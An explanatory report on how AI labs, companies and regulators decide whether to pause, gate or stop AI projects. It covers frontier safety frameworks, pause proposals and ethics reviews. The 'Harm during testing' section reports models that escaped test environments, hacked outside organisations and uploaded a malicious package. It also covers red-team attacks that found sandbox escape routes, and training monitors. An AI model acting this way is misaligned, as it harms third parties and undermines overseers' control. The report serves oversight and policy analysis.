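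Doubling the pace is a higher bar than it sounds, because it means fitting two normal years of progress into one, and the gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve by a factor of 3 in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling that pace would require a combined factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in one year. Automated research must also be a plausible cause of the increase. Anthropic clarified or revised this threshold in April and July 2026, and acknowledges that it has been hard to define.

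For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, the policy recommends that once AI can automate research, every developer make a strong argument that even the most powerful states couldn't steal or misuse its model to cause a catastrophe. At that point, Anthropic itself plans to research better security, keep and analyse records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish what it finds. The company hopes to meet the harder standard but doesn't unconditionally promise to.

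Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its released models and its riskiest internal ones. Under the 30-day rule for internal models, outsiders may read the analysis after staff have started using the model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, approve each report and any plans that depend on it. If the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors, must also approve.

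OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a Critical model in cybersecurity as one that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The 2025 framework calls for halting further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which is the clearest condition for stopping in the three frameworks.

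However, *adequate* is hard to define. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from an online forum, objected that the framework generally didn't specify how certain OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked, so it "isn't much of a commitment". In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published in November 2026, still used the High and Critical levels.

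Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, automated AI research and models that might evade human control. Each level has an alert threshold meant to be triggered before a model reaches it. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Google's rule that bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan after an alert. These bodies are part of the company, and most of the decision-makers at the other labs are also internal.

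Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't sufficiently mitigate a risk. This promise is broader than the others because it has no exception for what rivals are doing. But Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient, and its executives or their delegates make the final decision on a model.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic made a similar promise. It called its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The third version of the policy removed this language.

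Anthropic's main reason was competition. If a careful company pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic had also hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and governments moved slowly. Some of the safeguards also can't be provided by one company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against top-priority attacks by the most capable states as "currently not possible".

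Incentives were also a problem, as Williams and Freund describe. If reaching a threshold means a costly pause, a company has a reason to conclude that its model hasn't quite reached it. Removing the pause requirement could make the company's assessments more honest.

The old promise was never absolute. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version extended the exception to cases where any competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic nevertheless let people believe the promise was binding, and some of those people now trust its other commitments less.

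They were also concerned that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy a dangerous model. Breaking the old promise would have drawn public scrutiny, and keeping it would have been a convincing signal that the danger was real. If Anthropic now reported that a risk was unacceptable but defended deploying the model anyway, it would attract less attention than breaking the old promise would have. Other companies might also copy the weaker promise without adding Anthropic's new reports.

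Even so, Williams and Freund ended up more positive than they began. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would break or use its exception to avoid. But other critics signed a November 2026 statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026).

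The case for honesty is good, but the change has a drawback. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to invoke an exception, and defend doing so, to proceed without the required safeguards. It can now fall short of a recommendation without breaking any promise. The board and the trust must approve decisions based on rivals' behaviour, which replaces some of the lost pressure, but only inside the company.

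Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models at or near the threshold for automated research. In the first, it has a clear lead over its competitors. In the second, all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic has to catch up with them. Neither situation includes a close race in which at least one company is careless, which is what Anthropic says it is worried about. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to do so.

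The other labs have exceptions too. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported in 2025 that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. If every lab's standards depend on the others', one careless company could give all of them a reason to relax their standards.

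### Safeguard plans as planned mitigations

When a lab publishes the safeguards it intends to have ready for a future model, it is recording planned mitigations, much as the HEROS team did in its register. The same questions apply: who owns the work, when it is due, how anyone will know it succeeded, and what happens if it is late.

Anthropic's plan for models that could help with biological weapons worked well. In October 2024, the company described the protections it expected such models to need. They had four layers: limits on who could get access, filters that checked prompts and answers as they appeared, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for responding to new ways around the safeguards. Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding, but its policy required the safeguards once a model reached the capability threshold. Anthropic activated them in May 2025 and credits the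 policy with pushing it to develop the filters. The safeguards had to be ready before release, so the team that wanted to launch a new model also needed them to be finished.

Anthropic now keeps many of its future plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Some of the goals are easy to check, such as making its own testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to report flaws. By April 2026 the company had completed two goals, including the launch of a set of ambitious security research projects.

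But Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments. If it misses one, it has to report the failure, but the next model can still go ahead. The roadmap therefore has no equivalent of the last row in the HEROS register, where the ward totals were switched off because a safeguard was late. Anthropic says it will try to avoid weakening a goal merely because it can't meet it, and employees, the board and the public can see if it does. That may be enough for goals the company wants to meet anyway, but it is weaker protection when a safeguard would delay a valuable launch.

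Under OpenAI's framework, by contrast, a High model can't go on sale without sufficient safeguards. The plan therefore has a deadline and a consequence, but its test of success is vague. A developer could reasonably combine the two approaches by publishing measurable goals and making the most important ones conditions for release.

### What the EU code asks before and during training

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most powerful models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the rules are law, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

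The work can start before training ends. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. Since companies book computing power well in advance, they often know early. Under the code, the developer must have a safety framework ready within four weeks of the notification. The framework has to define risk levels, including at least one that the company's models haven't reached, and estimate when a future model might reach that level.

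During training, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen beforehand, such as after a certain amount of computing. It needs to complete a fuller assessment before release and send the results to the EU's AI Office. The code also says a company will continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. This is closer to a gate on training than anything in Articles 9 or 27 of the AI Act. However, the company writes its own criteria, and no official has to approve the training run.

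The EU code seems to have affected which risks the labs write about. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which relates the company's practices to the code and Californian law, has risk levels for harmful manipulation and loss of control. Neither is among the three categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the code requires companies to consider both.

### Harm during testing

An unreleased résumé filter usually can't hurt anyone outside the company, but in 2026 several frontier models did so during testing. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of a test environment and enter the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards to measure how good they were at hacking, according to its *Democratic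 governance of frontier AI, part II*.

Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In August the company found a fourth case, from January, in records that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

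All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

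In a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, testers deliberately switched on internet access and asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Better configuration would not have prevented this, because the testers had intended the model to have internet access.

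These incidents show a problem with capability thresholds. To find out how well a model can hack, a lab has to let it try to break into something, usually with its safeguards off. Such tests become more dangerous as the model's abilities do. Rules that take effect at release, or only after a test has shown that the model is dangerous, don't cover the testing itself.

OpenAI's framework had this gap because it required safeguards during development only for Critical models, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical when the models reached Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Anthropic's policy had a different gap, because its third version dropped the references to cyber operations. None of its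 four thresholds is therefore specifically about hacking, although the company puts cyber safeguards on its released models.

The delay in finding the January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, is also worrying. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk on 10 February, about six months before it learned of the break-in. A careful risk assessment can leave out the most relevant evidence if nobody has read the test records.

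Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company notified the affected organisations and arranged for METR to review the incidents. In October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites (Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, October 2026). The British institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

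OpenAI made larger changes to training itself. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model that had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

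Some work on Astra continued under the stricter rules, so the pause did not halt all development. But a leading lab did delay valuable training while its competitors carried on, which is some evidence that a lab can pause despite competition. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical, the first it had rated at that level, and set out the safeguards for its release.

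OpenAI also changed how it monitors training. Detectors now examine a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers. The company aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity, even without proof that something has gone wrong. A fast agent can do a lot of damage in an hour, so the isolation of the test environment still matters.

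To provide that isolation, OpenAI built offline environments and used its strongest models to attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found new routes to the internet and ways to escape hardened virtual machines. Learning this from a deliberate attack was far better than learning it from another incident like the Hugging Face one, but the findings also suggest that the next model may find something these models missed.

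In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would become safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now. If labs adopted it, they would have a gate before training somewhat like the one in Microsoft's 2022 Standard, but it would apply to a model's next stage rather than to a product idea.

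### Proposals to block or pace training

Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping the pause, and a gate inside one company doesn't solve that problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but proposed a law to address the problem in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier labs would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators on site. The government could block training it considered too risky. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

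Giving officials the power to block training would let someone outside the company make the decision before any harm occurred, which no framework or law described so far does. It would also address one of Williams and Freund's criticisms, that a company worried about collective action ought to push harder for regulation. But officials would face the same ambiguous tests as the labs. They would have to judge a model before it existed or stop a run based on early results, and a wrong decision could delay useful medicines as well as dangerous abilities.

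David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to control. Large labs can pay evaluators and wait 90 days more easily than a new competitor can. This is a reasonable concern about the details, although a law that applied only to frontier labs would spare most small companies. A rule can suit a large company and still protect the public, so the objection isn't evidence that the risks are low.

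On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026), they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

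To calculate it, a tester shows the model some text and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For *n* tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

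Perplexity avoids some of the problems with capability thresholds. A lab can measure it throughout training, without a laboratory trial and without letting the model attack anything. The lab can also estimate the result before a run begins, because perplexity falls fairly predictably as developers add computing power and data. A limit on perplexity could therefore apply to a training plan, whereas a hacking test can only be run once the model exists.

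Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who led some of the best-known research on that regularity, published Anthropic's perplexity figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

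The last objection is probably the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at finishing long tasks, including breaking into computers, with little or no improvement in how well it predicts ordinary text. A limit on prediction would give labs a reason to put their effort into this kind of training. The models that reached Hugging Face were dangerous because of what they could do with tools, which a perplexity score doesn't measure.

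Gaming is easier to manage. A lab could make a model's score look worse by withholding its best predictions, but an outside evaluator with access to the weights could run the test independently. A surprisingly good perplexity score might therefore be a useful trigger for testing specific dangers, though a poor score shouldn't excuse a lab from those tests.

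## Who can stop a project, and when have they done so?

The people who know most about a project's faults often lack the power to stop it. An engineer may be the first to see that a model treats women unfairly, but a manager controls the budget. Regulators and courts can overrule the manager, but they usually hear about the system much later.

| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
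| The team | Drop an idea, report a problem or refuse to work on it | A manager can give the work to someone else |
| Managers and executives | Cancel the budget or the launch | They also answer for revenue and deadlines |
| An internal review office | Set conditions, advise against a project or refuse approval | It sees only what staff report, and executives can overrule it |
| An outside ethics board | Give advice, object in public or resign | It has no vote on what the company does |
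| A funder | Withhold money | It has less influence once it has paid |
| A regulator or legislature | Ban a product or a use | It often learns about a system after release |
| A court | Order an organisation to stop | Somebody has to sue, and cases can take years |

A funder can intervene unusually early. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, for example, has required some grant applicants to complete an ethics review before receiving their money.

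The people a system affects have no formal vote, but they can sometimes get one of these bodies to act. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) includes the case of tenants in Brooklyn who worked with a legal group to oppose their landlord's plan for facial recognition at their building's entrance. The landlord dropped the plan in 2019, before installing anything.

### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review

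Microsoft has published an unusually detailed account of how its internal review works. Employees must report any project that could count as a Sensitive Use because of its effect on people's prospects, safety or rights. The review then has five steps:

1. An employee submits the case through a central tool. This may be an engineer, or a salesperson with a request from a customer.
2. A Responsible AI Champ, who promotes the company's policy within an engineering or sales team, gathers the facts with the project team and the Office of Responsible AI. They also look for earlier decisions on similar cases.
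3. If they find no precedent, or need more expertise, they take the case to a panel. Its members come from research, policy and engineering, and know about subjects such as human rights, privacy and security.
4. The panel can pass a difficult case to the Aether Committee, which advises senior leaders on AI ethics. Those leaders decide cases that are both new and high-impact.
5. The project team gets a set of requirements for its project, or advice not to proceed.

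Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training course for other organisations, illustrates this with a request from a law enforcement agency. The agency wanted to use facial recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. The panel considered each use separately. It refused to support the traffic stops because the technology made too many mistakes in uncontrolled settings and an error could lead to a wrongful arrest. It allowed a trial inside the prisons, as long as people stayed in control, staff received training, and the agency came back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else.

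Splitting the request this way let the panel reject the most dangerous use without rejecting the customer. It also makes refusals hard to count. According to the course, Microsoft explained the problems and the agency decided not to pursue the use in traffic stops, but in a blog post about what is probably the same case, Microsoft (2021) says it turned down the deal. A case in which the customer gives up after a discouraging meeting could be counted as a refusal, a withdrawal or an approval with conditions.

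Microsoft's published totals avoid this problem because they are counts of submissions. The company had processed more than 200 cases by January 2021, about 18 months after it began counting. The total had passed 900 by the end of 2023, including 300 from that year, and 1,900 by June 2026. Microsoft said in 2021 that it had declined to build or deploy some applications after review, but it did not say how many.

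Even a published refusal rate would need careful interpretation. If Microsoft turned down 1% of cases, the reviewers might be too lenient, or employees might have learned not to submit ideas that would be refused. More useful figures would be how many projects changed substantially, how many customers withdrew, and how often senior leaders overruled the panel.

IBM's review has a similar structure. According to IBM (2024), each business unit has AI Ethics Focal Points, employees who look for ethical concerns, deal with the risks of individual projects and forward some projects to the company's AI Ethics Board, which a committee of senior global leaders oversees. The main difference is that Microsoft requires all its employees to report cases that meet a list of triggers, while IBM relies more on the Focal Points' judgement about what to forward. Microsoft's rule probably catches more cases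 but creates more work for the central office. Both systems can miss a project if the people closest to it don't recognise the problem or don't want to.

Companies created these review bodies partly in response to outside pressure. Microsoft set up its ethics committee in 2017, and Google and IBM followed in 2018, as politicians and the public paid more attention to AI failures (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2021).

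### What studies of abandoned systems found

The largest tally of cancelled systems, *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), covers 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand, the UK and the United States had paused or cancelled. More than half were in policing and law. The researchers found the cases by asking experts for examples in 2020 and searching news reports, government documents and websites. They then studied 12 cases in detail and interviewed 23 people.

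Public bodies stopped 3 of the 61 systems during development, 9 after a pilot or test, and 31 after putting them into use. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoria, mostly on facial recognition, that the researchers classed as pre-emptive. Banning future use differs somewhat from stopping a project, and some of the police forces concerned may already have tried the technology. Excluding those 18 cases, 31 of 43 systems (72%) were in use before they were stopped.

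The researchers also recorded why each system ended. Most had more than one reason, so the numbers add up to 147.

| Reason | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The government agency doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
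| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Government decision about procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| A company withdrew the system | 3 |

Agencies most often stopped systems because they doubted that the systems worked. This was at least part of the reason in 31 cases, more than twice as many as those involving the agencies' own concerns about privacy or bias. A reviewer who can show that a system doesn't work may therefore have a better chance of stopping it than one who can show only that it is unfair. The "legal action" category includes bans passed by city councils, which were involved in nine of its 19 cases.

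Outsiders played a large part in ending systems already in use. Of the 31 systems that were put into use, 17 had attracted critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge. Even strong evidence could take a long time to have an effect. Australia's "robodebt" system, which wrongly accused thousands of people of owing money to the welfare agency, ran for nearly four years despite critical reviews, press reports and legal challenges.

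Johnson and colleagues studied companies as well as governments. They searched three databases of AI incidents, talked to experts, and chose 40 systems that critics had wanted to end. By the time they wrote, 24 of these systems had ended. Most of the 24 had been in use. In most cases the organisation that built or used the system made the final decision, and few organisations publicly explained it.

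Publicity could speed up the decision to stop. Oregon's child-welfare agency had spent four years piloting a tool to predict maltreatment. An Associated Press story about a similar tool in Allegheny County then led a US senator to ask the agency about racial bias, and two weeks after the story ran, the agency decided to drop its tool.

Courts and regulators took much longer to act. Lawyers in Idaho worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts before the state agreed to settle a case about an algorithm that cut disabled people's care. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission imposed a five-year ban on facial recognition at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had already switched off its system in 2020 after about eight years of use.

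It was easier to drop a system that nothing else depended on. The US National Eating Disorders Association shut down a chatbot that gave harmful advice, even though one of its executives had first accused a critic of lying about it. Arkansas had a harder time after a court ruled against the algorithm it used to allocate home care, because officials had to find another way to assess everyone, such as training people to do it. A team can make stopping later more realistic by planning and budgeting for a fallback before release.

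A few of the 40 systems ended before they could hurt anyone. Missouri published its plan for an algorithm to decide who qualified for home care, which gave legal aid groups and researchers outside the project time to analyze its harms before deployment. They worked with nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients and estimate how the new rules would affect them, and the state dropped the plan.

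A product can stay on the market after a customer stops using it. The company behind PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen, changed its name to Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its software. It kept selling to other cities, and another company later bought some of its technology. Johnson and colleagues count such a system as abandoned if at least one customer dropped it.

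Neither study can show what share of stopped projects end early. Redden and colleagues could find only systems that experts or the press knew about. Johnson and colleagues looked for systems with public critics, which is partly why outside pressure is common in their sample.

### Five cases

**Amazon's hiring model.** In 2014 Amazon set up a team to build a résumé filter that gave job applicants one to five stars. Reuters reported in October 2018 that by 2015 the company knew the model favoured men for technical jobs. The model had been trained on ten years of mostly male résumés, and it marked down those containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers made it ignore particular words, but they couldn't be sure that it wouldn't discriminate in other ways.

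The software also recommended unqualified people, sometimes almost at random. Executives lost hope in the project, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, more than a year after finding the bias. The poor recommendations may have contributed as much to that decision as the discrimination did. It is slightly unclear whether the model was ever used. Amazon said its recruiters never evaluated candidates with it, while Reuters' sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations without relying on them alone.

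**New Zealand's child-abuse predictions.** From 2012, New Zealand's government explored a model to predict which children would suffer abuse or neglect. In 2015, officials proposed to test it by scoring newborn babies and waiting to see whether the predictions came true, without intervening to protect the children at highest risk. The minister for social development, Anne Tolley, wrote on the proposal, "Not on my watch! These are children not 'lab rats'". She objected to how officials planned to measure the model's accuracy, so she didn't need accuracy figures to make her decision. The study didn't go ahead, and the government decided not to use the model.

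**Microsoft's emotion recognition.** In 2015 Microsoft began offering software that was supposed to read emotions from faces. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published a large review of the evidence, which found that facial movements don't reliably show what someone feels. For example, people scowl less than a third of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl for other reasons.

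Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire the feature that inferred emotions from its face service. It said that scientists don't agree on what emotions are, that the inferences may not hold across regions and groups of people, and that the feature raised privacy concerns. New customers lost access immediately and existing ones had a year to stop using it, but Microsoft kept the technology for an app that describes the world to blind people. The decision was part of bringing the face service into line with the company's new Standard, so an internal rule did lead to the stop. But the product had been on sale for nearly seven years by then, and a team could have asked in 2015 whether a face reveals an emotion.

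Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for police, had an outside AI ethics board. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of a drone carrying a Taser. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company was developing such a drone to stop school shootings. The board objected publicly the same day. Axon paused the project three days later, but nine board members still resigned.

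The board had assessed the idea early and given clear advice, but the company paused only after the dispute became public. Axon had followed the board's advice in 2019, when it agreed not to put facial recognition on body cameras. That decision didn't last either, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list.

**Microsoft's services for an Israeli intelligence unit.** In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August the *Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate, and on 25 September it announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled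 some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

By then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere, so the decision may have had little effect on the surveillance. Microsoft said that it doesn't look at what customers store, and that the *Guardian* had provided information Microsoft couldn't have found on its own. Internal reviewers can't catch this kind of problem before a sale if the customer describes an ordinary use.

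### Early refusals and the public record

Most of these stops followed a failure or outside criticism. Amazon acted after its model had performed badly, and Axon and Microsoft's cloud business acted after bad publicity. OpenAI paused training in August 2026 after its models had broken into another company's systems. The New Zealand case is the only one in which someone stopped the work based on a proposal, and the government had already been exploring the idea for three years.

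But companies do sometimes refuse projects early. In September 2020, Google's cloud business considered using AI to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to. It turned the idea down after weeks of internal discussion because the system could perpetuate biases around race and gender, according to *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters story published by Euronews. Since early 2020, Google had also been blocking new features that analysed emotions, more than two years before Microsoft withdrew its own. IBM rejected a client's request for an advanced facial-recognition system.

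The public learned about these decisions only because the companies' ethics chiefs described them to Reuters. *Money, Mimicry and Mind Control* (2021), Claims Journal's version of the story, notes that nobody had reported the vetoes before. Companies have little reason to announce a product they never started, since doing so could embarrass a customer, give competitors an idea, or raise questions about why someone had proposed the product.

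A calculation with invented numbers shows how badly this can distort the record. Suppose that organisations reject 50 ideas on paper, cancel 10 systems after testing and withdraw 7 after release. The public hears about 2% of the rejected ideas, 20% of the cancelled tests and all the withdrawals:

| When the project stopped | Actual number | Share the public hears about | Number on the public record |
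|---|---|---|---|
| On paper | 50 | 2% | 1 |
| After testing | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| After release | 7 | 100% | 7 |

In this example, 70% of the stops on the public record come after release, close to the 72% in Redden and colleagues' sample, but the true figure is about 10%. The real numbers could be very different, and early refusals may be as rare as they appear in the public record. The evidence supports the narrower claim that stopped projects the public hears about have usually already failed or attracted criticism.

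Without naming customers, companies could publish how many proposals they received each year, how many they approved, changed or refused, and what stage each project had reached at the time. Redden and colleagues recommend public registers of the systems that governments use. If these registers kept entries for cancelled systems, other agencies considering a similar system could find out what went wrong.

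### What weakens a reviewer

Money already spent makes a project harder to stop, even though it can't be recovered. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked people whether a company should spend the last of its research money on a plane that radar couldn't detect, although a rival was already selling a better one. Among participants, 85% said yes when the company had already spent 90% of the project's budget, compared with 17% when it hadn't started the project.

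These were answers to a questionnaire, and a company risking real money may be more careful. Still, the result supports reviewing a project before it has used much of its budget. If that is impossible, it may help to give the final decision to someone who didn't approve the original spending.

Reporting lines matter because a reviewer may depend on the people who want the product. Microsoft's Champs work inside engineering and sales teams, which helps them hear about projects early but could make it awkward to oppose one. The company's Responsible AI Council consists of corporate vice presidents from across the business, including engineering and sales, and is led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. They have the authority to stop almost anything but are also responsible for releasing products. Nearly 30% of the Sensitive Uses cases in the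 year to June 2026 were systems built for particular customers, so a refusal could cost one of these executives' divisions a sale.

Launch dates add to this pressure. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. In a recording from the previous autumn, an executive told the team that pressure from Scott and the chief executive to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very, very high". Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased its overall investment in this work. But it lost people who worked alongside product teams and could influence a design before formal review.

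Teams can also bypass the reviewers. Microsoft (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with OpenAI to review powerful models, including GPT-4, before their first release. In June 2024 the *New York Times* reported a former OpenAI employee's claim that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this, then acknowledged that some tests had used an early version of the model before the board reviewed it. A technical control, such as a lock on the model that only the board can remove, would be harder to bypass than a review meeting.

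A person who objects may lose their job. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation. Either way, her departure gave colleagues a reason to keep their own objections quiet.

Anonymous reporting reduces the risk to employees who raise concerns. Microsoft's employees can report AI incidents anonymously, according to the company's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, and Microsoft has since updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. Anonymity works better for reporting a fault in a large product than for objecting to an idea that only five people have discussed, because a manager can easily guess who in such a small group complained.

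Since January 2026, California law has also protected certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, and since August the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. An engineer who thinks a planned hiring model will hurt applicants would usually get little help from either. Harm to applicants is not a catastrophic risk, and most of the Act's requirements for hiring models don't apply until December 2027, so there may be no breach to report.

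## Does early harm analysis change what gets built?

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how people at companies try to develop AI responsibly. This is the broadest evidence on whether teams consider harms early, but most of it is practitioners' accounts of their own work. The much rarer studies of actual decisions suggest that early analysis can change a design, especially when money depends on it, but they don't show whether fewer people are harmed as a result.

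### What 161 studies of industry found

The review covers peer-reviewed papers in which researchers questioned or observed people who work on AI in industry. Deng and colleagues started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields up to August 2025, and followed citations until they found nothing new. All nine reviewers have published studies of this kind and five work at Microsoft Research, so they know the field well but are partly reviewing their own work.

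Teams now seem to think about fairness earlier than they used to. In the older studies, many teams had never tested for fairness, and others did so only after a public complaint. The staff in Passi and Barocas's car-loan project were fairly typical in never explicitly debating fairness while they defined the problem. Deng and colleagues cite five recent studies in which teams looked for biased data and unequal effects on marginalised groups while they were still formulating the problem.

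Companies also consult users more than they did before 2023, but usually through design researchers and after deciding on the core features. Users can then report that a feature works badly, but they have little influence over whether the product includes it.

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give this work lower priority than the rest of AI development. Practitioners describe small teams, short deadlines and managers who object when a safeguard would delay a launch. A team may therefore notice a harm earlier than it would have in 2019 but still have no time to address it.

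Most of the evidence comes from interviews, which were the main method in 106 of the studies. Surveys appeared in 28 and workshops in 26. Only two studies ran controlled experiments, in which researchers assign a treatment to one group and compare its results with those of a similar untreated group.

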